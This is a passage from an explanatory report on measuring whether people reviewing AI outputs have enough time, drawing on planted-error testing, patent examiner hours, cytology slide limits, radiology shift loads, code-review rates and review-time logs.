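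*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) tested what people do with extra time. Jiayin Zhi of the University of Chicago and colleagues gave participants 10 or 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay from a set of documents, a task that took about 20 minutes in pilot tests. Some could use a large language model from the start, some only in the last third of the session and some not at all. The longer session greatly improved the essays of people who had started alone, but only modestly improved those of people who had the model from the start. Fu, writing for the university, reports that people with early access added very few arguments of their own when they had more time, and went back to the documents less often. Reviewing is a different task from writing an essay, but reviewers given a fluent AI draft could easily do the same.

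In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake spent longer on their decisions and, if anything, deferred more to the AI system when it was wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) studied how pressure from time limits and financial incentives interacts with ways of explaining an AI system's advice. Some combinations improved people's use of the advice, and others worsened it.

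Many of these participants were members of the public working on unfamiliar puzzles, often for less than a minute per puzzle. Applying their review times, or even the effect sizes, to an engineer reviewing a refund system would be rash. An organisation needs to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors.

### Planting errors in the queue

Researchers can calculate a catch rate because they know which answers are wrong. An organisation usually doesn't know how many errors its reviewers have missed, but it can add some known errors to the queue.

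Airports have tested screeners for years with a system called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the software reveals that it was a test and removes the picture so the screener can check the bag again. If the screener misses it, the software shows that too. The weapon isn't real, so missing it puts nobody in danger.

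Planting errors in AI drafts is more awkward, because the error is part of the draft itself and could reach a patient or a customer. Biro and colleagues (2025) avoided this risk by running a simulation in which no replies went to real patients. They gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some containing errors, and the doctors often sent the faulty ones without correcting them. A result like this is enough to show that a review isn't working, but to find out whether more time would help, an experiment must also vary the review time.

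A hospital that wants its doctors to catch 95 per cent of wrong drug doses in AI-drafted consultation notes would need to do the following.

The best source of realistic errors is mistakes the system has actually made, collected from complaints and audits. If it has confused a weekly dose with a daily one, a hospital testing its doctors can make the same change to a correct note. The doctor must have access to the information that reveals the error, or a missed error will reflect missing information rather than poor review. The catch rate also depends heavily on the mix of errors. In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, across all the trials that allowed some checking, the reviewers caught 89 per cent of the figures copied from another company, which left an obvious duplicate in the brief. They caught only 44 to 67 per cent of the other kinds of planted error, such as swapped digits or a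 figure from the wrong period.

Planted notes should arrive at ordinary times, in the usual format, from ordinary clinics. If they all carry the same editor's name or come in on Friday afternoons, doctors will learn to spot them. Whoever prepares the notes shouldn't also review them.

A doctor should be credited with catching the error only for correcting that dose or sending the note back because of it. Returning the note over a misspelt surname doesn't count. Lijo similarly counted an error as caught only if the reviewer replaced it with the true figure. The hospital should also count how often doctors object to correct doses, since a doctor who objected to every dose would have a perfect catch rate, and it should record the time spent on each note.

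**Planted errors should be removed before they do harm.** When a hospital plants errors in notes for doctors to review, its software has to hold each altered note after the doctor signs it and restore the correct version before a pharmacist or anyone else can see it. A second person should confirm that every planted error is gone. The correct version then needs a proper review, since the doctor may have stopped reading after finding the planted error. If signing a note immediately sends a prescription, the hospital should use a simulation instead. A software company can plant errors in a copy of its program that never reaches customers.

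The whole procedure needs a trial run. Halfway through Lijo's experiment, it turned out that three company names contained an invisible character that made every lookup of those companies fail, so Lijo had to repeat 23 trials. If nobody had noticed, the failed lookups could have been mistaken for poor reviewing.

#### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to check whether planted errors are a fair substitute for an AI system's own. It divides the share of the system's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that the same reviewer misses. If doctors miss 10 per cent of planted wrong doses but 30 per cent of the AI's own, the ratio is three, and the planted errors make the doctors' review look better than it is. A ratio near one means the planted errors are a fair substitute. To find the real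 errors, the hospital would have to have someone thoroughly re-check a random sample of signed notes, and any errors that person also missed would make the ratio too low.

Ghanem reports no experiment with this measure. But the student-grades task shows the problem, since participants caught 48 to 67 per cent of the reversed predictions and no more than about 40 per cent of the system's own mistakes. Lijo planned a comparison with natural errors but couldn't make one, because the AI system that wrote the briefs made none in 140 attempts. As AI systems improve, more organisations will have this difficulty.

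#### How many errors to plant

Suppose the doctors catch all of the first 30 planted errors. It is tempting to conclude that they miss almost nothing. But if they really missed one error in ten, they would still catch 30 in a row about 4 per cent of the time. To find the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence, solve

(1 − miss rate)³⁰ = 0.05

which gives a miss rate of 9.5 per cent. So a perfect result on 30 errors only shows that the catch rate is probably above 90 per cent. A quick approximation for any perfect score is three divided by the number of errors planted.

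The doctors would have to catch 59 out of 59 planted errors to show a catch rate of at least 95 per cent, and 299 out of 299 to show 99 per cent. A team that truly catches 99 per cent of errors has only a 55 per cent chance of catching 59 in a row, so the hospital would often fail a team that easily meets its standard. Planting more errors and allowing a few misses makes the test fairer without making it less strict.

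| Errors planted | Misses allowed | Chance that a team with a 99% catch rate passes | Chance that a team with a 95% catch rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 5% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 5% |

The hospital should choose a row before it starts. If it plants 59 errors, sees a miss and then continues to 93, the confidence level no longer holds.

These numbers apply to one kind of error and to the average of everyone tested. If 20 doctors each see three planted errors, the hospital learns almost nothing about any one doctor. One exhausted doctor could be responsible for most of the misses. When misses cluster like this, the results are also less informative than the same number of independent trials, so the hospital needs to plant more errors than the table lists.

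### Rare errors and suspected tests

Planting errors makes errors more common, which can change how people review. In a 2005 paper in *Nature*, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. One reason is that people give up sooner when nearly every earlier search has found nothing. This is sensible to some extent, since the best checking time under Lijo's formula also gets shorter as errors become rarer. But doctors reviewing a very reliable AI system may then spend less time on each note and miss a larger share of its few mistakes, even if the time available stays the same.

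When errors are rare, people may also want stronger evidence before they call something an error. A slightly high dose looks suspicious to a doctor who found two wrong doses that morning, but a doctor who hasn't seen a wrong dose since spring may assume that a colleague had a good reason for it. More time with the note won't necessarily change that assumption, though requiring the doctor to look up every unusual dose might.

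This makes the planting rate hard to choose. If 0.5 per cent of notes contain a wrong dose and the hospital plants errors in another 5 per cent, doctors will meet eleven times as many errors as usual, and their measured catch rate will probably be too high. If the hospital plants an error in only one note in 200, a doctor who signs 40 notes a day will get one every five working days. Collecting 59 planted errors from that doctor would take 295 working days. Twenty such doctors could produce 59 in about three weeks, but the hospital would learn only their average catch rate.

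On the other hand, more frequent errors may improve the review. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts lost vigilance because an automated system was reliably right, and recovered it when the system's reliability varied. A hospital that wants attentive doctors might therefore keep planting errors, but it should expect the catch rate to hold only as long as it does so.

Warning reviewers that a claim is unverified may not make them check it. In one version of Lijo's experiment, the prompt understated the error rate but also told the AI reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the stated rate unverified and then checked nothing. Human reviewers might respond better, but such a warning is weak protection.

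Reviewers who suspect a test have more reason than usual to keep looking, because they assume there is an error to find instead of wondering whether there is one. A doctor reviewing notes may slow down for the week, concentrate on doses because the last test was about doses, or stop reading carefully after finding the planted error. The first two make the measured catch rate too high, and the third may leave real errors in the same note.

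The hospital can look for signs of this in its time records. If the average time per note rises from three minutes to five in the week a test starts, the catch rate applies only to five-minute reviews. It would be better to tell doctors that planted errors may appear at any time, then plant them at a low rate for months, so that the possibility of being tested becomes a normal part of work. Ghanem also recommends keeping the set of planted errors secret and changing it regularly.

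### Giving randomly chosen items more time

If doctors catch 80 per cent of errors and their hospital wants 95, they are falling short, but not necessarily because they lack time. The most direct way to find out is to give them more time on randomly chosen items and see whether the catch rate rises. The choice has to be random because reviewers otherwise spend longest on the items that look difficult.

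The first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues comes close to this test, since it gave every participant randomly varied amounts of time and the researchers knew which predictions they had reversed. The double-speed radiology study also changed review time, by having radiologists read faster than usual. Neither took place in a working review queue with the usual interruptions and deadlines, where the test would be most informative.

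The hospital could run this experiment by planting wrong doses at a steady low rate and randomly assigning some sessions a lighter load, so that doctors have six minutes per note instead of three. It should vary whole sessions rather than single notes, because a doctor who has six minutes for one note and three for the next can shift time between them. It should also compare how much time doctors spend on each note, because they may not use the extra time. Participants in the student-grades experiment couldn't move on until the time ran out, yet only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all of it.

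| Time used | Catch rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The doctors were short of time |
| Rises | Stays the same | They lack knowledge, information or a good method |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | They think the note needs no more checking, or don't want to do more |

If the catch rate rises but is still below 95 per cent, the hospital should try nine minutes. It can stop adding time when the catch rate reaches the target or stops improving.

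People used to rushing can keep rushing when they have more time, which can hide a real shortage of time. In their smaller experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute shifts with and without clocks. Once people had worked against the clock, they stayed fast in the next shift without one, and the clocks had no significant effect on how often they followed faulty advice. The effect appeared only when each person worked either with or without a clock throughout. A hospital that gives rushed doctors one quiet afternoon may see no improvement and wrongly conclude that time isn't the problem. A fairer test would keep doctors under each condition for a few weeks, or give a separate group the lighter load for the whole trial.

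Extra time can also make reviewers trust the AI less. Rastogi and colleagues gave people a longer time, 25 seconds, only on questions where the AI system was unsure, and didn't explain why. Participants became more likely to reject its *confident* predictions, including correct ones. The researchers suspected that the long pauses had made the system look worse than it was. If doctors come to believe that the notes in a light session are suspect, the test will measure their suspicion as well as the effect of time.

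The test also needs more planted errors than a simple pass mark does. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 80 to 90 per cent, the hospital would need about 200 planted errors at each workload. For a rise from 60 to 80 per cent, it would need about 80 at each. A small clinic won't reach those numbers soon, so it would do better to pool its results with those of other clinics that use the same AI system.

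## Error rates when reviewers work faster: patents, cell slides, scans and code

Few organisations will ever run a randomised trial of review time, but many already have years of records on how long reviews took, each reviewer's workload and which errors were found later. These records can show what happens when reviewers have less time, though they are easy to misread.

Radiologists at one American hospital spent an average of 16.3 minutes on the brain and spine scans they got wrong and 14.8 minutes on those they got right, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*. Difficult scans probably take longer and lead to more errors, so these figures don't mean that radiologists should read faster.

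Statisticians call this *confounding*. A third factor, here the difficulty of the scan, affects both the review time and the number of errors. Confounding can also make rushing look harmless. If a manager gives the longest queue to the best engineer, that engineer may rush and still miss fewer errors than a weaker colleague with a short queue. A day may also be busy because many simple items arrived.

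The most informative records come from workplaces where a rule changes how much time reviewers have, for reasons unrelated to the item under review, and where the same reviewer works before and after the change. The US patent office has had such a rule for decades.

### Patent examiners with half the hours

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious from what already exists. To reject an application on these grounds, the examiner has to search earlier patents and publications, called *prior art*, and explain in writing how they rule out the applicant's claims. The patent office allots hours for this based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allotment by 10 to 15 per cent. For an application about artificial intelligence, a junior examiner (GS-7) gets 45.1 hours and a senior one (GS-14) gets 23.4. For simple tools, they get 19.7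 and 10.2 hours.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions to study the effect of review time. They matched 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, to staff lists covering about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so senior examiners shouldn't get easier ones. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions across grades, which removes lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners.

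Under patent law, a shortage of time should also lead examiners to grant too many patents, rather than make a mixture of wrong grants and wrong rejections. An examiner has to grant an application unless they can find and explain a reason to reject it, and granting takes almost no justification.

| Measure | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 | Change after adjusting for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
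| Applications granted | 68% | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
| Share of rejections based on obviousness | 45% | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner supplied | 55% | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| US patents that Europe and Japan also granted | 44% | – | −7.0 points |

Obviousness rejections and the share of prior art that came from the examiner both fell as examiners' hours fell. Obviousness rejections are especially slow to write because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents. The examiner's share of prior art is a rough measure of how hard the examiner searched.

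The timing of the changes also suggests that examiners' allotted hours affect grant rates. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down while the examiner stayed at the same grade. From their ninth year at GS-14, examiners' grant rate was over five percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to write better rejections, but have less time to write them after the next promotion.

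When Frakes and Wasserman separated the effect of experience from that of shorter time allotments, they found that grant rates rose during an examiner's first few years and then fell with further experience. This corrects an earlier study of 10,000 applications filed in January 2001, in which Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that examiners with more years of service granted more patents. Lemley and Sampat acknowledged that shorter time allotments might be partly responsible, but they had no data on promotions.

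#### Were the extra patents invalid?

Senior examiners might grant more patents because they make more mistakes, or because they recognise good inventions that they would once have wrongly rejected. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 US patents whose applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those they granted at GS-7. If examiners grant more patents and the average quality falls, the additional patents must be worse than average.

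A patent can be worse than average and still be valid. The conclusion that the additional patents are invalid depends on assuming that examiners decide correctly when they have enough time. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge this, and call the foreign decisions an imperfect benchmark.

Promotion can change supervision as well as hours. Examiners at the top grades can sign off their own work, so they might grant more patents because nobody is checking. However, grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. Examiners cut back mainly on the slowest kind of rejection, which they would have little reason to do if they were just careless. The data still can't rule out that supervisors informally relaxed their checks on newly promoted staff. At the lower grades, the estimates that separate the effect of promotion from that of experience rely on the minority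 of examiners who waited a long time for promotion, and those promoted faster may differ.

Promoted examiners are more experienced and so presumably need less time, but the results suggest that the office cut their hours by too much. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7 examiner, the office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. It would also have to add staff or let the queue grow, though by their rough calculation the savings on lawsuits would more than cover the extra pay.

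The policy has changed little since. *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, gives the example of a fishing lure application for which a junior examiner may get 30.2 hours, more than twice as long as the most senior examiners get. In most of GAO's focus groups, examiners said they often cut their prior-art searches short. Patent office officials replied that additional time has diminishing returns. Returns surely diminish at some point, but examiners who stop searching early have probably not reached it.

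To repeat this analysis, an organisation needs a reliable measure of error. GAO found that patent supervisors don't have to check a random sample of an examiner's work, can leave some errors out of the examiner's evaluation, and can give a passing score even when all the work they checked contained errors. The error rate in records like these could stay steady even if the real rate doubled.

For reviewers of AI outputs, too, approving is often less work than rejecting. An engineer can approve a coding agent's change with one click but has to find and explain a fault to send it back. A rising approval rate among engineers who are short of time is therefore a warning sign, unless the agent has improved.

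### A legal limit on slides per day

In a Pap test, a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist searches a slide of cells from the cervix for signs of cancer or precancerous changes. In November 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that cut-rate laboratories were giving screeners an incentive to rush. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) the next year, and rules under that law limit how many slides one person may screen.

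A screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, or 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine 50. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each screener based on performance and reassess it every six months (Gagnon, Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*, 2012). The regulation forbids laboratories to use the 100-slide maximum as a performance target.

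#### Slides that a machine has already searched

An imaging device now scans the slide and directs the screener to the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. If the screener sees nothing wrong there, the slide can pass without anyone examining the rest of it. Otherwise, the screener has to examine the whole slide.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such device in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day, and another about five years later with a limit of 170. Laboratories and inspectors then disagreed about how to count a slide that needed both kinds of review. The FDA settled this in July 2010 by counting a slide as half if the screener looks only at the areas the machine chose, and as one and a half if the screener goes on to examine all of it (Paxton, 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*).

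The daily maximum therefore depends on how often the screener sees something suspicious. If a share *f* of slides needs a full examination, the average slide counts as 0.5 + *f*, and a total count of 100 allows

100 ÷ (0.5 + *f*) slides.

If no slides need a full examination, the limit is 200 slides at 2.4 minutes each. It falls to 143 if one slide in five needs a full examination, and to 100 if half do. This weighting is a sensible way to set workloads for other machine-assisted review, because a reviewer whose AI system flags more problems automatically gets fewer items. But the weights have to match the time each kind of review takes. Paxton reports that most studies found screeners 30 to 50 per cent more productive with the machines, whereas the first limit let them examine up to twice as many slides.

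#### Is 100 too many?

Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that officials had set the original daily slide limit "without any scientific backing". She said recent studies had found that screeners catch a smaller share of abnormal slides as they screen more slides, so a laboratory should choose the catch rate it wants and set its limit to match, even if that meant only 40 slides a day.

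Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College, said that some directors thought 100 was too many for anybody, while others believed that some screeners worked better at higher volumes because they got into a rhythm. He estimated that laboratories set the personal limit at 100 for 95 to 99 per cent of screeners. If he was right, the requirement to adjust limits to each person's performance had little effect.

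Some states have set lower limits. California's was already 80 slides a day in 2010. New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) published a proposal in August that would allow 80 gynaecological slides a day, or 100 if the total includes other kinds.

Moriarty credited the workload limits with much of the improvement in screening since 1988, when some laboratories had quotas of more than 200 slides a day without machine assistance. That is plausible, but laboratories also began re-examining old slides and tracking how often each screener found abnormalities. A comparison of the years before and after the law can't separate these effects.

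A limit also requires good time records. Bredt had never inspected a laboratory that had itself noticed a screener exceeding the limit. Laboratories checked that nobody exceeded 100 slides but often failed to lower that limit for people who screened for only part of the day. Moriarty thought that most screeners spent at most seven hours a day at the microscope, which would make their true maximum 87 slides. In a public comment to a federal advisory committee, Roberson (2012) asked for more accurate records that separate screening from data entry and rest breaks.

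The regulation's provision for automated and semi-automated screening devices covers AI-based systems that pick out suspicious cells. It requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions, so those instructions determine how many slides a person may review with each system. This is a rare legal limit on the workload of people who review what a machine has selected.

### Radiologists on busy days

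No such law limits how many scans an American radiologist may read. Radiology departments keep detailed records of their work, and researchers have used those records to compare busy shifts with quiet ones.

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, analysed more than 250,000 CT and MR scans that 16 neuroradiologists read between 2014 and 2020. This was the same group whose wrong readings had taken longer than their correct ones. Errors were found when someone amended a report or when radiologists on duty re-read three randomly chosen scans. The records contained 643 errors, or 2.36 per 1,000 scans.

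| Scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 11–19 | 1.34 |
| 20–28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |
| 67–90 (included in the row above) | 3.03 |

The error rate on shifts with 67 to 90 scans was 2.26 times the rate on the quietest shifts, or 126 per cent higher. The paper gives the increase as 226 per cent, but that is the ratio. Above 90 scans, the ratio fell to 2.07, but few shifts were that busy. Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift.

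The general pattern is more convincing than that exact range. The researchers tried many cutoffs between quiet and busy shifts and kept the ones that gave the clearest statistical difference, which tends to exaggerate the gap. They didn't account for shift length, although 25 scans in six hours is twice the pace of 25 in twelve. However, busy shifts may have included more simple scans, which would make the true effect of haste larger than it looks.

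Their records also contain only a fraction of the errors. Other studies found major errors in 2 to 6 per cent of radiology scans, roughly ten to twenty-five times the rate here. Comparing quiet and busy shifts is fair only if the department was equally likely to discover an error from either.

#### A statistical trap in counting bad days

In a study of 49 diagnostic errors, Kasalak and colleagues at the University Medical Center Groningen found that radiologists had read 21 per cent more than their own daily average on the days they made the errors, Radiology Business reports. Comparing each radiologist with their own average keeps differences in speed and care between radiologists from distorting the result.

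But someone who reads 60 scans has twice as many chances to make a mistake as someone who reads 30, so days with an error would be busier than average even if the error rate per scan never changed. The difference grows with the variation in workload. When errors are rare, the difference as a fraction of the average workload is the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the average. If a radiologist's daily workload has a standard deviation of 46 per cent of its average, error days will be about 21 per cent busier than average by chance alone (0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.21).

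The same problem affects a study of a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Health Imaging reports that shifts with at least one major error averaged 119 scans, at 13 an hour, both higher than on shifts without one. An organisation analysing its own reviews should divide errors by items reviewed, as Ivanovic and colleagues did, before it compares busy days with quiet ones.

#### When the workload falls during a shift

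Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) counted errors more completely in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*. At their hospital in Shanghai, senior radiologists review every emergency report that a junior colleague writes. Over 37 randomly chosen shifts, the senior radiologists corrected 23 per cent of 8,338 reports in ways that could affect treatment.

On night shifts, the workload fell from about 30 reports an hour before 2 a.m. to 10 an hour afterwards, and the share that needed correction fell from 22.9 to 19.0 per cent. Tiredness should have raised that share, but the drop is still small for a workload two-thirds lighter, and the mix of patients may have changed overnight. The seniors may also have been tired, and so noticed and corrected fewer errors.

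Error rates may depend on how reviewers organise their reading as well as how much they read. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches in organized mammographic screening?* cites research in which radiologists who read mammograms in uninterrupted batches called back fewer women for further tests but found just as many cancers.

Professional guidelines on pace differ widely. Ivanovic and colleagues note that Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommended a maximum of six CT or MR scans an hour in 2012, and the Japanese College of Radiology four an hour in 2022. Over a nine-hour shift, those rates would allow 54 and 36 scans, well above the 19 to 26 that Ivanovic and colleagues favour. The American College of Radiology has no official guideline for reducing errors this way. Records like these support the double-speed experiment's finding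 that haste increases errors, but they don't yet give a number another hospital could safely adopt.

### Lines of code per hour

Software engineers often repeat the rule that a reviewer should read no more than about 200 lines of code an hour. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) provides some of the best evidence for it. The study analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers following the Personal Software Process, a training method in which people record how long each step takes and every defect they find. The developers reviewed their own programs before testing them, so defects that surfaced later showed what the reviews had missed.

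Slower code reviews caught a larger share of the defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for differences in the developers' ability. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half the defects, which is effective by the standards of software development but far short of 95 per cent. If reviewing 200 lines an hour catches half the defects, the search formula implies that catching 95 per cent would take 4.3 times as long, or about 46 lines an hour. Even that could be too fast, because some defects are much harder to find than others.

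#### The study at Cisco

The other familiar source is a study by Smart Bear Software, which sells a code review tool. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that 50 developers at Cisco Systems used the tool for 2,500 reviews over ten months. The study's figure of 200 lines refers to the amount of code in one review, though people often cite the study for the 200-line rule. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a review exceeded 200 lines, and advises a maximum of 200 to 400 lines per review.

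Smart Bear Software's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* recommends reviewing fewer than 300 to 500 lines of code an hour. According to a blog post by Conley, reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. Above 450 lines an hour, they found fewer than average in 87 per cent of cases. Reviewers also became much less effective after about an hour.

These figures are weaker evidence than Kemerer and Paulk's, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. If reviewers find two defects in every change, whatever its size, they find 20 per 1,000 lines in changes of 100 lines and only five per 1,000 in changes of 400 lines. The lower rate could mean that reviewers missed more in the larger changes, or that those changes had fewer defects per line. Reviewers also go quickly through simple or repetitive code, which probably has fewer defects. The defect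 counts come from only 300 of the 2,500 reviews.

#### Code that AI systems write

Both studies predate AI coding agents, so their figures describe how people review code that people wrote. Kemerer and Paulk's developers already understood the programs they were reviewing, while an engineer reviewing an agent's work must first work out what the code does, so 200 lines an hour may be too fast. On the other hand, an agent's code might contain fewer careless slips and be easier to follow.

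*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI-generated contributions went through more rounds of review than human ones. It also cites a study of the Mozilla project, from well before AI systems wrote much code, in which reviewers missed bugs in 54 per cent of the changes they approved. AI review tools may not make up for this, since reviewers who used them reported more minor problems but no more serious defects.

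If an agent writes 2,000 lines of code in an afternoon, an engineer reviewing 200 lines an hour needs ten hours to check them. Before letting its engineers review faster, a company could run a randomised trial to compare how many planted defects they find at 200 and 400 lines an hour. Each review should contain the same amount of code, or the company won't know whether a difference comes from the pace or the size of the change.

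## Records of the time people spend reviewing AI outputs

Software for approving code, clinical notes or insurance claims usually records the time of each step, so that managers can see who approved what and when. An organisation can use those records to estimate how long its reviewers look at AI outputs, without running a trial or asking anyone.

### What review software records

Engineers at Meta review code in a tool called Phabricator, which stores details of each change, every action by its author and reviewers, and the times of the main events (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). Some tools also log when a reviewer opens an item and scrolls through it.

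| Event | What it helps to establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | When reading could have begun | People open an item and then do something else |
| Scrolling | Which parts were on the screen, and for how long | People may not read what is on the screen, or may read it in another program |
| Comment | That someone engaged with a particular passage | A careful reviewer may find nothing to comment on, and AI tools also comment |
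| Approval | When the review ended | People can approve many items at once |

An analyst estimates review time by adding up the gaps between events, leaving out any gap long enough to suggest that the reviewer had stopped. Suppose an engineer opens a change at 10.00, scrolls at 10.02 and 10.05, comments at 10.09, scrolls again at 10.49 and approves at 10.51. The estimate is 11 minutes if the analyst leaves out gaps of more than ten minutes, and 51 minutes if the limit is an hour. The shorter estimate is right if the engineer went for coffee at 10.09, but the longer one is right if the engineer spent those forty minutes running the code in another window.

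No limit will be right for every review. A company can choose a reasonable one by recording which program a few willing reviewers are using from minute to minute, then finding the limit that makes the log match those recordings most closely. It should also report its results under a shorter and a longer limit. If reviewers seem rushed under one but not the other, the log can't show whether they had enough time.

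Comment counts need careful interpretation now that AI systems also review code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a company that has been trying since mid-2025 to double the number of pull requests each engineer merges. According to Vaughan (2026), the paper warns against treating review statistics as a measure of human oversight. For example, an AI tool may have written eleven of the twelve comments on a change that looks thoroughly reviewed.

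### Counting reviews that were too short

An analyst can check a whole log against the reading-speed limit of 800 words a minute by dividing each approved item's word count by 800 to get the minimum review time in minutes, then counting the reviews that took less. The minimum for a 2,000-word report is two and a half minutes.

Here the analyst should use the most generous estimate of the reviewer's time, which is all the time between first opening the report and approving it, including breaks. If even that is under two and a half minutes, the length of the breaks doesn't matter. The analyst should also leave out words the reviewer had already seen, such as standard paragraphs or an earlier draft, and check whether people print reports or read them as email attachments.

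If 120 of 1,000 approvals are still too short, reviewers approved at least 12 per cent of the reports without reading them in full. The true share is probably higher. A second count at 300 words a minute, the top of the usual range, would show how many reviewers probably skimmed. For code, a software company would have to use as its threshold the shortest time in which its own engineers have found planted defects.

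The average review time can look adequate even when most reviews were too short. For example, a reviewer who approves nine 2,000-word reports after 30 seconds each and spends 55 minutes on a tenth averages almost six minutes per report.

#### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

Sometimes the average review time is enough to show that reviews were too short. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on how the American health insurer Cigna denied claims for certain tests and treatments. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of what Cigna would pay for, and company doctors signed the denials when the two didn't match. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

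The Cigna doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds per claim probably weren't reading the claims. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that they could submit denials fifty at a time. If they did, the average is a few seconds of clicking divided by the number of claims. Someone reading 800 words a minute would get through only sixteen words in 1.2 seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software does simple matching and isn't AI, that it speeds up payment to doctors, and that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. A patient can still be left with the bill. If the matching is so simple that a doctor has nothing to add, Cigna could defend the software on its merits, but the doctor's signature would not be evidence of a review.

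Patients sued in California in July 2023, arguing that a doctor should have decided whether their care was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

#### Google's raters and their timer

The Guardian reported in September 2025 on contract workers who rate the answers of Google's AI systems. One said the time limit for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and that raters had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more, in that time. Google replied that the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models.

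These reviews would easily pass the reading-speed test. An average reader needs about two of the fifteen minutes to read 500 words, which leaves thirteen for checking facts. Whether that is enough depends on the answer. Checking ten factual claims at two minutes each, for example, would take twenty minutes, seven more than the rater has.

A time limit also makes the log less informative. If a task closes after fifteen minutes, the log can't include a twenty-minute review. At most, it will show that many reviews end just before the limit. That is a good reason to suspect that reviewers need more time, but measuring how much more requires removing the limit for a while.

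### Why days of waiting say little about minutes of reading

Most published figures on "review time" in software measure elapsed time, which includes waiting. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that the software company LinearB analysed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations and found that changes by AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. One reason, which more reading time would not fix, is that an agent's change may have no clear owner to make sure it gets reviewed.

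Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University produced the largest study of such delays. They used records of 300 million work events from Jellyfish, a company that analyses software development, covering more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. They compared each company before and after it adopted AI coding tools. After companies adopted agents, they produced 30 per cent more lines of code and 23 per cent more pull requests, but the rate at which they completed features showed no statistically significant change (UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*). The average time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49 per cent, from 7.03 to 10.48 days (TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*).

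Almost all of those extra three and a half days must be waiting, and waiting can grow quickly when a queue gets only a little busier. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where items arrive at random and one person handles them in turn,

average time from request to decision = working time per item ÷ (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of the reviewer's reviewing hours already taken up. If *u* is 60 per cent, 23 per cent more requests bring it to 74 per cent, and the average time to a decision rises by 53 per cent, although each review takes exactly as long as before. If *u* starts at 80 per cent, the same increase makes the wait more than twelve times as long. Real teams share out reviews and put them off for other work, so this doesn't explain the 49 per cent. It does show that a rise of that size is possible without any change in how carefully people review.

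#### Were the reviewers rushing?

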